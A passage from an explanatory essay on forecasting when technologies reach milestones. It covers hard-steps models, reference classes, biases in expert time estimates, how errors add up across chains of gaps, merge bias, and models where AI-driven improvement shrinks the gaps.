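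The 99% depends heavily on the starting assumptions. It's impossible to tell from the dates whether an average time is long or extremely long, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues initially allowed averages of up to ten billion billion years. In a three-step version, a cap of about 40 billion years would have put 10% of the probability on rates that give intelligent life more than a 10% chance. They consider a cap that low unrealistic.

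*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes that the steps may not have been hard, and that each may have happened fairly quickly once the environment allowed it. The long gaps would then have been spent waiting for suitable conditions. There is also little agreement on which steps to count. All eight published lists that the paper compares include the origin of life, but only five include photosynthesis that produces oxygen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version in which the last transitions were impossible until there was enough oxygen. Faster rates became more plausible, but more than 60% of the probability still went to rates that would produce intelligent life less than once in a trillion tries.

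Someone studying technology has an advantage over someone studying evolution, because failed projects often leave records. In the example of the 10,000 inventors, about 1,400 would have a prototype after 30 years, and all 10,000 together would have spent about 279,000 years trying. Dividing 279,000 by 1,400 gives about 200 years, the true average. This is the same calculation as 26/5, with the failures counted as unfinished gaps.

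Multicellular life seems to have evolved independently more than 40 times, so it cannot be extraordinarily unlikely. Similarly, if several laboratories reach a milestone without copying each other, a forecaster has much less reason to suspect that the first success was a fluke. It is unknown how often hard steps distort the histories of real technologies, but the risk is greatest when a forecaster relies on a few famous successes from a field where most projects failed.

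### Choosing the reference class

The estimate also depends on which past cases the forecaster treats as similar. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) fitted a model of sudden steps separated by waits to 25 technologies in six markets. They found that neither Moore's law, which describes steady growth in the power of computer chips, nor a similar rule for data storage held for every technology even within one market. But technologies in the same market tended to resemble each other. Waits were longer where there were more competitors, and shorter for technologies that entered the market late or had already gone through several steps.

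A forecaster who wants to predict the next gap for a new battery might start with other batteries, then check whether they had a similar number of competitors and were at a similar stage. Yin and Wang's contests suggest that she should also ask whether developers could see and build on each other's best designs. If far fewer people worked on the older batteries, she can try measuring the gaps in researcher-years and converting back to calendar time. A gap of ten years with 100 researchers is 1,000 researcher-years, which 500 researchers would complete in two years. This estimate is optimistic if the researchers duplicate each other's work, or if a step such as a durability test takes the same time regardless of how many people work on it.

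A forecaster should also find out what took up the time in each past gap. If battery makers waited six years for a cheaper metal and then needed only one year to finish the design, the seven-year total is a poor guide when the metal is already cheap. A better estimate would use the one year, along with a separate estimate for anything the new design still depends on.

Each of these requirements leaves fewer cases. Suppose only three past gaps closely match the new battery, and they average 3 years, while gaps across a broad set of energy technologies average 7. The three gaps could easily be short by luck, but the broad set may be too different from the battery to be a reliable guide. A common compromise is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the close cases when there are more of them. The weight on the close cases is n/(n + k), where n is the number of close cases and k is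 the variance of gaps within a typical field divided by the variance of the averages between fields.

If gaps within a field have a standard deviation of 4 years and the fields' averages have a standard deviation of 2, k is the ratio of the variances, 16/4, or 4. The three close cases then get a weight of 3/7, or 43%, and the estimate is 0.43 × 3 + 0.57 × 7, or about 5.3 years. With 20 close cases, their weight would be 83% and the estimate would be 3.7 years. The formula is less reliable when gaps are heavy-tailed, since a single long gap can change both variances.

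There is rarely one correct reference class, so a forecaster can easily choose the one that gives the answer she already expected. She can guard against this by writing down her selection criteria before calculating any averages, and by repeating the estimate with another reasonable class. If the average gap is 3 years for batteries and 7 for energy technologies, her range for the next gap should reflect that difference as well as the variation within each class.

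## Asking experts for gaps or for dates

When past cases are scarce, a forecaster has to rely on experts' judgement. She can ask an expert for the date of a milestone, the gap before it, or the time each part of the work will take. The answers often conflict, even when they come from the same person. In most experiments on the subject, people predict how long their own tasks will take, usually minutes to months, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasts of technology over decades.

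### The planning fallacy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. *Backward planning*, a paper on predicting completion times, describes it as an optimistic bias that persists even though people know that similar tasks have taken longer. Kahneman and Tversky thought the bias arose because people focus on the details of the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out.

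Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured the bias in 1994 by asking psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Their estimates for how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible averaged 49 days, still a week too short. In another experiment, students were less optimistic about when they would finish a computer assignment if they first worked out how long similar assignments had taken them.

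Buehler and his colleagues also compared students' predictions for themselves with predictions for someone else. Students finished their own assignments an average of 1.3 days later than they expected, while those predicting for another student named dates that were 1.7 days too late. So an outsider may avoid the optimism without being more accurate. An engineer forecasting when her own laboratory will finish a new battery is like the students predicting for themselves. If she forecasts when anyone in the field will finish one, she is closer to an outsider.

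### Listing the parts before estimating the whole

In 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested a simple remedy that psychologists call unpacking, in which people list the components of a task before predicting how long it will take. For example, people who list everyone they must buy Christmas presents for tend to predict that their shopping will take longer. Moher reports in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* that Kruger and Evans found unpacking led to longer estimates and reduced the planning fallacy.

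Reminding people what a task involves can change their estimates considerably. In one experiment, people predicted that formatting a document to match an edited copy would take 8.5 minutes on average. Others, who were reminded of details such as italics and special characters, predicted about 13 minutes. Checklists may have a similar effect in real projects. Predictions were 10% too low on average for projects that used them and 38% too low for projects that didn't, although teams that use checklists may also be better organised in other ways.

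Later tests of unpacking have been less encouraging. Huang (2021) randomly assigned online workers to two versions of a survey, one of which unpacked a to-do list, and failed to show that unpacking reduced the planning fallacy. In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reported that unpacking lengthened estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance rather than missing knowledge.

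*Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* offers a possible reason for the mixed results. It predicts that listing a task's typical components won't change an estimate, because people would have thought of them anyway. Listing unusual components should lengthen or shorten the estimate, depending on how long they take. If so, reminding a vaccine expert that a trial needs volunteers will barely change the forecast, but asking whether anyone has a factory to make the doses might add years to it.

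### Estimating each part separately

A forecaster can also ask for a separate time for each part and add the times up. Forsyth and Burt (2006), in *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation*, found that most people gave rounded estimates that were too long, and that grouping short tasks together made the estimates more accurate. In three later experiments, they found that people allowed significantly less time for a task as a whole than for its parts added together. The effect remained when participants in one of these experiments marked a time line instead of giving a number, so rounding probably doesn't explain it.

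In two experiments with small office tasks, estimating tasks separately gave longer totals than estimating them together, but the longer totals were more accurate in only one experiment. One group estimated three tasks together and three others separately, while a second group did the reverse. In the experiment where people generally overestimated, the separate estimates were 9% and 10% too high, and the combined ones were 2% and 5% too high. In the experiment where people generally underestimated, the separate estimates were 0% and 8% too low, and the combined ones were 13% and 26% too low.

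One likely cause is that people overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found this pattern for tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes, with overestimates mostly for tasks under two minutes. Suppose an expert's estimates always fall halfway between the true length and four years. She will estimate an eight-year gap at six years, which is two years too short. If a forecaster splits the gap into four two-year steps, the expert will estimate each at three years, for a total of twelve, which is four years too long.

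Moving an uncertain estimate towards a familiar average can be sensible for a single step, but repeating the adjustment for every step and adding the results can make the total too long. Splitting the forecast into steps also lengthens the total justifiably, by reminding people of work they would otherwise forget.

Professionals don't always give longer totals when they split a project into activities. For *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen recruited seven teams, 17 people in all, from a large IT consultancy. Each team estimated one software project as a whole (top-down) and another by adding up estimates for its activities (bottom-up). The projects had taken 1,340 and 766 hours of work.

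| | Adding up activities | Estimating the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate, 1,340-hour project | 1,406 hours | 1,413 hours |
| Average error, 1,340-hour project | 23% | 45% |
| Average estimate, 766-hour project | 999 hours | 1,091 hours |
| Average error, 766-hour project | 31% | 55% |

The bottom-up estimates were more accurate even though they were slightly shorter on average. They also varied less from team to team. But the comparison favoured the bottom-up method, because every participant had used it before, while most were unused to the top-down method. Jørgensen also allowed 90 minutes for bottom-up estimates and only 60 for top-down ones.

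The accuracy of the top-down estimates depended heavily on whether teams recalled similar projects. Two teams did, and remembered how much work those projects had taken. Both came within 12% of the right answer, while the other five were off by an average of 67%. An expert who knows close precedents may therefore do well to estimate a gap as a whole, while one who knows none may do better to consider its parts. This conclusion is tentative because the evidence comes from only two projects and seven teams.

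### Longer estimates and better calibrated ones

Lengthening every estimate can correct a tendency to be too early without making the ranges better calibrated. Suppose ten gaps turn out to last 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 12 years, and an expert gave each an 80% range of two to four years. Her range contains four of the ten gaps, and five of the other six are longer. If she splits the work into parts and this adds two years to both ends, the range becomes four to six years. The misses are now almost balanced, with four gaps shorter than the range and three longer, but the range contains only three gaps. A range of one and a half to ten years would contain eight, as an 80% range should.

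Experiments suggest that splitting a task into parts does little to reduce overconfidence. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, Connolly and Dean ran two experiments in which advanced programming students estimated their own working times for whole projects and for subtasks. Almost half of the actual times fell below the students' 1st percentile estimates or above their 99th, when only 2% should have. Splitting the projects made no difference to this overconfidence, and neither did training or the order or wording of the questions. Encouraging the students to set generous upper and lower limits reduced it significantly.

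Jørgensen's teams showed the same problem. They chose their own ranges and said how likely each was to contain the true figure. With each method, their stated chances averaged 86%, but only three of seven ranges contained the true figure. When at least one member claimed to know very much about how to do the work, the ranges were narrower and only one of four contained the true figure, compared with five of the other ten.

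Experts may also give narrow ranges to appear competent. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Predictions and the Uncertainty of the Future*, describe software professionals who compared four developers' predictions for the same job. Most ranked the developer who said "between 900 and 1100 work hours" the most competent. Only 9% chose the one who said 500 to 1,500 hours, and 55% ranked that developer the least competent, although the wider range was more likely to be right.

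### How the form of the question changes the answer

An expert's answer can be hard to interpret even when it is a single number. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked software developers for a time estimate and then asked what they had meant by it. Of the developers, 37% meant the time needed if nothing went wrong, 27% the most likely time, 9% a time that would very probably be enough, and 5% the median, while 22% didn't know. If one expert gives a best case for the first gap and another gives a median for the second, the sum of the two estimates has no clear meaning.

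Estimates can also change when the question fixes the time instead of the task. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked some software professionals how much work a job required and others how much they could complete in a given number of hours. The second group gave much lower estimates of the work required. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik attribute this to anchoring, in which a number in the question pulls answers towards it. By analogy, asking what a field will achieve by 2035 might produce more optimistic answers than asking when it will reach a particular milestone.

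The length of the period also matters. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, students imagined that they had read part of a book and estimated either how long 2 or 32 pages had taken them, or how much they had read in 3 or 48 minutes. Those who estimated amounts of work thought they would be less productive over a long period than a short one, the reverse of the usual bias when estimating times.

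Katja Grace and colleagues found similar effects when they surveyed AI researchers about future technology. They asked some respondents when the chance of an advance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked others for its chance within fixed numbers of years. Both questions ask for points on the same curve, so a consistent person would give matching answers, but respondents given fixed numbers of years tended to make later forecasts. This is the opposite of what the software experiment might suggest, so a forecaster can't assume that fixing the time always makes people more optimistic.

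The description of the milestone made a much larger difference. In their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Grace and colleagues asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

The 69-year difference is hard to defend as a real gap. An occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able, or almost able, to do every occupation. If a forecaster asked researchers how many years after the first milestone the second would arrive, few would probably answer 69.

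The inconsistency remains even though subtracting medians doesn't normally give the median gap and different people answered the two questions. If every respondent thought that all occupations would become automatable no later than all tasks, the combined forecast for occupations should also be no later, apart from chance differences between the groups. The wording of the question mattered more than a year of progress in AI did. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

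One possible explanation resembles unpacking. Respondents answered questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before considering all occupations, which may have made them think harder about the most difficult cases. Thinking about difficult cases can correct an estimate that is too short, but it can also make an estimate too long, so 2116 isn't necessarily the better forecast.

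### Getting both forms from the same expert

A forecaster can use such contradictions to improve an expert's answers. She starts by defining both milestones and explaining that she wants percentiles, not a best case. She then asks for the earliest and latest plausible dates before the median, since generous limits reduced overconfidence in Connolly and Dean's experiments. Asking for the time under ideal conditions before the realistic time can also help. This raised the realistic estimates of one group of software professionals by 30%.

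The interviewer asks for the gap and the dates in separate sessions, so that the expert is less likely to subtract one date from another. With several experts, half can give gaps first and half dates first. The gap question should be conditional: "If the first milestone arrives in 2035, how much longer will the second take? What if it arrives in 2050?" A longer gap for 2050 shows that the expert expects the second step to be slow if the first one is.

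Suppose the first milestone is a fusion pilot plant that supplies electricity for a year, and the second is a commercial plant that does the same. An expert gives the pilot plant a 30% chance of completing its year in 2035, 40% in 2040 and 30% in 2050. If the pilot plant succeeds in 2035 or 2040, she puts the gap at five years (40%) or ten years (60%). If it succeeds in 2050, she puts the gap at ten years (40%) or twenty (60%). Multiplying and adding these chances gives the second column below. The last column shows the dates she gave directly.

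| Commercial plant by | From her gaps | From her gaps, with licensing | From her direct dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 46% | 12% | 15% |
| 2050 | 70% | 46% | 40% |
| 2060 | 82% | 70% | 65% |
| 2070 | 100% | 82% | 85% |

The forecaster shows the expert that her gaps imply a 70% chance by 2050 while her direct dates imply 40%, and asks what could explain the difference. She realises that her gaps covered construction but left out licensing, which she expects to take five years before construction can begin. Adding five years to every gap gives the third column, which is close to her direct dates. The forecaster can average the third column with her direct dates to resolve the small differences that remain, which gives a 43% chance by 2050.

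If the expert can't explain a large mismatch between their answers about gaps and dates, an average is a reasonable compromise, but the forecaster should report both original answers. Changing one to match the other would hide the disagreement without showing which was right. Keeping the originals also lets the forecaster score the gaps and dates separately later.

The expert's record can help set the width of the range. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen recommend comparing past predictions with what happened. Suppose half of the gaps an expert previously predicted lasted less than 1.3 times her estimate, and 90% lasted less than twice it. If she now predicts three years, the adjusted median is 3.9 years and the 90th percentile is six years. If the distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve, the 10th percentile is about 2.5 years.

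Preferably, someone else should make this adjustment. In one experiment, software developers remained strongly overconfident about their own tasks even after seeing their past errors, while other developers given the same information judged the uncertainty much more realistically.

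## Adding gaps together: how error accumulates

To predict a date, a forecaster has to combine her estimates for every gap in the chain. Adding the averages gives the right average for the total, but adding the medians or the ends of the ranges usually gives the wrong median or range. The width of the final range depends mostly on whether the errors in different gaps are independent.

### Averages add, but medians often don't

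The average total time is the sum of the average gaps, whatever the gaps' distributions and whether or not the gaps affect each other. In the earlier vaccine example, the gap from animal study to successful trial averages 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.6 years. The gap from trial to licence averages 2.3 years, so the average time from animal study to licence is 7.9 years.

Medians don't follow this rule. Suppose a new engine needs three steps, and each takes one year if the first design works (60%) or six years if the engineers have to start again (40%). The median for each step is one year, so adding the medians gives three years. But the chance that all three first designs work is only 0.6³, or 22%. The median total is eight years, the time needed if exactly one first design fails, and the average is nine.

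The sum of the medians is too early because a median doesn't reflect how long the long waits are. Any single step will probably be quick, but at least one of the three will probably be slow. The vaccine medians of five and two years did add up to the right total, but that was luck, since there were only two gaps with three possible lengths each.

Adding averages can also mislead when gaps are heavy-tailed, like the earlier ones that lasted one year nine times out of ten and 41 years otherwise. Ten such gaps take 50 years on average, but there is a 35% chance that they take ten years, a 39% chance that they take 50, and a 26% chance that they take 90 or more. A forecaster who published "50 years, give or take a few" would be wrong most of the time, so she should publish the whole distribution.

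### Independent errors and shared errors

Two gaps might each turn out two years longer or two years shorter than expected, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, the total is four years too long a quarter of the time, four years too short a quarter of the time, and right the other half, when the errors cancel. The squared errors for the four equally likely outcomes are 16, 16, 0 and 0, which average 8, so the root-mean-square error is about 2.8 years. If both gaps always err in the same direction, the errors never cancel and the total is always wrong by four years.

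The same reasoning works for any number of gaps. The variance is the average squared error, and the standard deviation is its square root. For two errors a and b, the squared total error is a² + b² + 2ab. When the errors are independent and average zero, the 2ab term also averages zero, so the variances add. For n such gaps, each with standard deviation s, the total has variance ns² and standard deviation s√n. When every gap has the same error, the total error is n times that error, so its standard deviation is ns.

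Real errors usually lie between these extremes. If every pair of gaps has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is ns²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). A ρ of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means they always move together. The table uses a standard deviation of two years for each gap.

| Number of gaps | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2 years |
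| 5 | 4.5 years | 6.0 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 6.3 years | 10.6 years | 20 years |
| 20 | 8.9 years | 19.6 years | 40 years |

Even a weak correlation matters in a long chain, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of gaps. Cost estimators for large projects have the same problem when they add up the costs of components. In *One Number to Correlate Them All*, Harris (2023) considers a project with 100 components whose costs have a correlation of 20%. Assuming no correlation would understate the standard deviation of the total cost by about 80%. The formula above gives 78%.

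In the vaccine example, the original table treated the two gaps as independent and gave an 80% range of 2032 to 2038. If a single cause, such as the level of funding, instead makes both gaps short (30% probability), both medium (40%) or both long (30%), the licence arrives in 2031, 2034 or 2040. The median is still 2034, but the 80% range grows from six years to nine.

A recession can slow every step in a field, and a better instrument can speed them all up. Misjudging the general pace also makes the forecast errors correlated, even if the steps themselves are unrelated. In ordinary projects, Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues (2012) found in *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core* that the times of different activities are usually correlated.

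Splitting a gap into parts makes a forecast look more certain than it should if the forecaster treats the parts as independent. Suppose she expects a step to take six years, with a standard deviation of three. She divides it into nine parts of eight months and gives each a standard deviation of four months, again half the expected time. If she treats the parts as independent, the standard deviation of the total is 4 × √9, or 12 months. It has fallen from three years to one, although she has learned nothing new about the technology. If she split the step into 100 parts in the same way, it would fall to less than four months.

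### Estimating the typical gap from a few past cases

A forecaster who uses the average of past gaps to predict each future gap unavoidably repeats any error in that average. If the average is six months too short, every gap in her forecast is six months too short.

Suppose she has m past gaps with standard deviation s and wants to forecast the next n. Assume that all the gaps are independent and come from the same distribution. The average of m gaps has variance s²/m. She multiplies this average by n to get her forecast, which multiplies the variance by n², so the error in the average contributes n²s²/m. The future gaps will also vary by chance around the true average, which contributes ns². The variance of the forecast error is therefore

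ns² + n²s²/m.

With five past gaps and a standard deviation of two years, the standard deviation of the forecast error is as follows.

| Gaps ahead | From chance in future gaps | From error in the average | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 0.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 | 4.5 years | 4.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 6.3 years | 8.9 years | 11.0 years |

The numbers in each row combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 4.5 and 4.5 give 6.3. The two sources of error are equal when the forecaster looks as many gaps ahead as she has past cases, and beyond that point the error in the average is larger. Collecting 20 past gaps instead of five would reduce the standard deviation for ten gaps ahead from 11.0 years to 7.7. Collecting more could not reduce it below 6.3 years, because that part comes from chance.

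The forecaster also has to estimate s from the same five gaps, and a sample that small can easily make gaps look more regular than they are. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, she can allow for this by using Student's t distribution, which has wider tails. An 80% range then extends 1.53 standard deviations either side of the forecast instead of 1.28. If the past gaps average five years, her range for ten gaps is about 33 to 67 years, compared with 36 to 64 without the correction.

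### A test on technology costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this formula on the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. In their version, each year corresponds to a gap, and that year's change in the logarithm of the cost corresponds to the gap's length. They forecast costs by assuming that the average yearly change over the last m years would continue. If the yearly changes are independent with standard deviation K, the average squared error τ years ahead is K²(τ + τ²/m), which is the formula above with different letters.

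They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they made a forecast from a past date using only the previous five yearly changes, then compared it with what happened later. Repeating this for every possible date gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Because some technologies have much more erratic costs than others, they divided each error by the recent variation in that technology's cost before combining the results.

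The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what independent yearly changes would produce, so a typical error was about 1.4 times as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond could match the errors by assuming that good and bad years come in runs. In their revised model, 63% of each year's surprise recurs the following year. This gives neighbouring years a correlation of about 0.45 and, over long periods, multiplies the variance by (1 + 0.63)² / (1 + 0.63²) = 1.9.

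The 63% figure deserves some caution because they chose it to fit the forecast errors. When they estimated it directly from the cost histories, they got about 25%, which was too low to explain the errors. The direct estimates are unreliable because each history was short, often fewer than 20 years. But the higher figure may also reflect something else, such as occasional lasting changes in a technology's rate of progress. Either way, the simple formula with independent errors gave ranges that were too narrow.

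The test may also make trends look more dependable than they are. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to decide whether its cost had fallen significantly, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. This left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. Even the remaining 53 tended to improve slightly more slowly than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, although Farmer and Lafond had less data for those forecasts.

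Lengthening the history m from 4 years to 16 reduced the errors about as much as expected if each technology's average pace stays constant. A gap forecaster with 16 comparable past gaps should therefore hesitate to use only the latest four unless she has a specific reason to think the pace has changed.

Correlation between yearly changes matters most when estimating the chance of unlikely outcomes. By 2013, solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, and Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. If they had treated the yearly changes as independent, they would have estimated a chance of about 1% from the same figures.

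A cost forecast also implies a forecast of when the cost will reach a given level. With the solar figures, the median forecast is a 63% fall in price over ten years. The chance that the price has fallen that far is about 14% after five years, 50% after ten and 81% after twenty. So the fall could easily take twice as long as expected, even though the forecast of the logarithm of the price is symmetrical. Like the studies of records and electronic components, this is only indirect evidence about chains of milestones.

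### Six gaps with wide ranges

The formulas so far give a standard deviation, which is enough to describe a total that follows a bell curve. Gaps with long overruns need more care. Trietsch and colleagues recommend the lognormal distribution for activity times and checked it against records from several sources. They had to allow for rounded figures and for the Parkinson effect, in which people who finish early don't report it.

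Suppose a chain has six lognormal gaps, each with a median of 12 months and an 80% range of 4 to 36 months. If the gaps are independent, the forecaster can approximate the total in four steps:

- The 90th percentile is three times the median. In a bell curve it lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so the logarithm of each gap has a standard deviation of ln 3 / 1.28, or 0.857.
- The average of a lognormal gap is its median multiplied by e^(0.857²/2). This gives 17.3 months. The standard deviation of each gap is 18.1 months.
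- The six averages add up to 104 months. The standard deviation of the total is 18.1 × √6, or 44 months.
- The lognormal distribution with that average and standard deviation has a median of about 96 months and an 80% range of about 57 to 161.

The last step is an approximation, because the total of several lognormal gaps is not itself lognormal and there is no known exact formula for its distribution. *The Metalog Distributions and Extremely Accurate Sums of Lognormals in Closed Form* (Keelin, Chrisman and Savage, 2019) explains this and gives a more accurate method for 2 to 100 independent gaps with the same distribution. The simple approximation is good enough here, since nobody knows the range of a future gap to the nearest month.

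If the gaps are perfectly correlated, all six are long or short together, so the total is six times any one of them. Its median is 72 months and its 80% range is 24 to 216 months. A forecaster who adds up the six medians, the six 10th percentiles and the six 90th percentiles gets the same figures, so she is in effect assuming perfect correlation.

| Correlation between the logarithms of the gaps | Average | Median | 80% range |
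|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 months | 96 months | 57 to 161 months |
| 0.5 | 104 months | 83 months | 36 to 195 months |
| 1 | 104 months | 72 months | 24 to 216 months |

Assuming that the gaps are independent makes the range too narrow if they are correlated, because long and short gaps then cancel each other out less. Even if a forecaster's estimates for the individual gaps are perfectly calibrated, her 80% range of 57 to 161 months will contain the outcome only about 56% of the time if the true correlation is 0.5. With perfect correlation, that falls to about 43%.

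The US Government Accountability Office advises in *Correlation between Cost Elements* that correlation matters more when an organisation plans around the 80th percentile than around the 50th. This rule is reasonable for costs that are only slightly skewed. In the six-gap example, correlation moves the median by two years, less than it moves the 90th percentile but still too much to ignore.

Most forecasters would use a computer simulation for a chain like this. In each round, the program draws a random length for every gap and adds them up. After 10,000 rounds, the forecaster sorts the totals and takes the 1,000th, 5,000th and 9,000th as the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile. To include a correlation of 0.5, the program draws one bell-curve number, Z, per round for the general pace and a separate one, E, for each gap. It then sets each gap to 12 × e^(0.857(√0.5 Z + √0.5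 E)), so a high Z lengthens all six gaps in that round. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid progress in AI, also used a simulation with correlated gaps.

The right correlation between gaps is hard to know. With several completed chains from the same field, a forecaster can check whether chains with a slow first gap also tended to have slow later gaps. Otherwise, she can run the simulation with a low correlation and a high one and publish both ranges. If a decision would be the same under both ranges, she doesn't need a better estimate of the correlation.

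### Milestones that need several things at once

Steps that run in parallel need a different calculation. Suppose a vaccine trial needs a factory and a network of clinics, and each has a 50% chance of being ready by month 12. If they are independent, the chance that both are ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Planners call this effect merge bias because it occurs where separate paths in a schedule merge.

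Merge bias can make a schedule too optimistic even when every estimate in it is right. In an example from GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, a building project ends when workers finish testing both the electrical system and the plumbing. Each test has a 60% chance of finishing on time, so the project has a 36% chance. Adding a heating test with the same chance lowers the project's chance to 22%.

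The delay can be large when the ranges are wide. If the factory and the clinics each have a median of 12 months and an 80% range of 4 to 36, like the gaps in the previous example, the median date for having both is month 19. By then each has a 71% chance of being ready, and 0.71 × 0.71 is about one half. A forecaster who took the later of the two medians would expect the trial to start seven months earlier.

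The bias is smaller when one path has slack. In the Navy's missile example, the earlier branch had 27 weeks to spare, so a delay on that branch would have affected the date only if it was longer than that.

Large projects can have dozens of merging paths. GAO reviewed the schedule for the US Coast Guard's third National Security Cutter, whose preliminary delivery depended on 57 converging activities. The work was already five days behind. The programme had listed only one risk for the 3,920 activities remaining, and nobody had run a simulation to measure the combined effect. GAO doesn't give each activity's chance of finishing on time, but even if each had an independent 95% chance, the chance of all 57 finishing on time would be only 5%.

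Assuming independence makes a merged milestone look too late, and it makes the range for a chain of consecutive gaps too narrow. For example, if the same supplier determines when both the factory and the clinics are ready, they may always be ready together. The chance of having both by month 12 is then 50%, instead of the 25% that independence implies. A simulation with a shared pace can account for both effects.

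A milestone can be expected sooner when there is more than one way to reach it. If either of two independent vaccines would be enough, and each has a 50% chance of success by month 12, the chance that at least one succeeds by then is 75%. With the same wide ranges as before, the median time to the first success falls from 12 months to about seven and a half. The benefit is smaller if both vaccines depend on the same untested idea, because they will then tend to fail together.

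### Gaps that shrink

The examples so far assume that later gaps are about as long as earlier ones. That may be wrong if each advance speeds up work on the next. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which AI systems help to improve AI software, so the gaps between improvements tend to shrink. The paper says that its numbers are not predictions of AI development.

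In the version that is easiest to follow, each step doubles the quality of the software. The chance of completing a step stays constant while researchers are working on it, which means that the standard deviation of each gap equals its average. Each gap is on average 0.763 times as long as the one before. Measured in units of the first gap, the average total is

1 + 0.763 + 0.763² + 0.763³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.763) = 4.2.

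An endless series of gaps therefore takes only 4.2 times as long as the first gap on average. Nothing can double forever, so the model must break down before the end. The gaps are independent, so their variances add. Each variance is 0.763², or 0.582, times the previous one, so the total variance is 1 / (1 − 0.582), or 2.4. The standard deviation is the square root of that, or 1.5 first gaps. In 90% of cases, the whole series takes between 2.1 and 7.1 first gaps.

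Most of the uncertainty comes from the early gaps. The first gap accounts for 24% of the average total time but 42% of the variance, and the first three account for 56% of the average and 80% of the variance. If all the gaps had the same average length, more errors would cancel in a longer chain. Here, the later gaps are too short to offset large errors in the early ones, so even infinitely many gaps give about the same relative uncertainty as seven equal ones.

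The distribution has a longer tail on the late side because a slow first gap is enough to make the total very long, while a very short total requires several short early gaps. Li and colleagues took an average of 4.5 months for the first doubling from a working paper on automated AI research. If that figure is right, the total averages 19 months, and 90% of outcomes fall between about 10 and 32 months.

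Passing a milestone narrows that range in months but not as a percentage of the time remaining. After each doubling, the remaining time averages 4.2 times the next gap, with the same relative spread as at the beginning. Someone who knows the model perfectly can give a range of a few weeks near the end only because little time remains by then.

The range also depends on the size of each step. If progress comes in 1% improvements instead of doublings, with the same initial pace, the range shrinks to 15.5 to 17.9 months. If each step is a tenfold improvement, the range is 6.9 to 57 months. The narrow range depends on the small improvements being independent, so it has the same weakness as splitting a six-year gap into 100 parts. A shortage of computer chips could delay hundreds of small improvements at once.

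All these ranges are based on a known factor of 0.763. In practice, the forecaster would have to estimate it, and an error would affect every gap after the first. At a factor of 0.9, the average total is 10 times the first gap, and at 0.99 it is 100 times. Li and colleagues prove that if a forecaster can't rule out factors arbitrarily close to 1, the average total can be infinite, even though every factor below 1 gives a finite total. The median remains usable as long as the forecaster thinks the gaps will probably shrink.

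They illustrate this with a distribution chosen to match a published range for how strongly research effort drives software progress. It implies about a 26% chance that the gaps don't shrink at all. If they do shrink, the median total is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of exceeding five years and a 7% chance of exceeding ten. These figures ignore chance variation in the individual gaps, so the long tail comes entirely from not knowing how fast the gaps shrink.

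The model also assumes that gaps can become arbitrarily short. Li and colleagues show that an endless series of improvements can't happen in a finite time if there is any fixed delay before each one can help with further research. If every step in a chain includes a three-month training run that can't overlap with the others, ten steps will take at least 30 months, however quickly researchers do the rest of the work.

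## Revising a forecast when a milestone arrives early, late or not at all

Suppose a chain has three gaps of two years each, so the forecaster expects the last milestone in year 6. The first milestone then arrives a year late, in year 3. If the cause, such as a laboratory fire, affected only that step, the other two gaps should still take two years each, and the last milestone moves to year 7. If the whole field is slower than she thought, perhaps because it is short of engineers, the other two gaps also stretch by half, to three years each, and the last milestone moves to year 9.

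The same reasoning applies to an early arrival. When the first gap takes one year instead of two, the forecast for the last milestone moves to year 5 if only that step was quick, or to year 3 if the whole field is moving twice as fast as expected. The forecaster should also check whether the developers saved time by postponing work that the next step needs, such as building a factory. If they did, the next gap will probably be longer than forecast.

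### Partial pooling

Often the forecaster can't tell whether a delay is local or general. Partial pooling is a compromise in which she adds part of the delay to each remaining gap. The right share depends on where the variation in gaps comes from:

share = variance from the general pace / (variance from the general pace + variance peculiar to each step)

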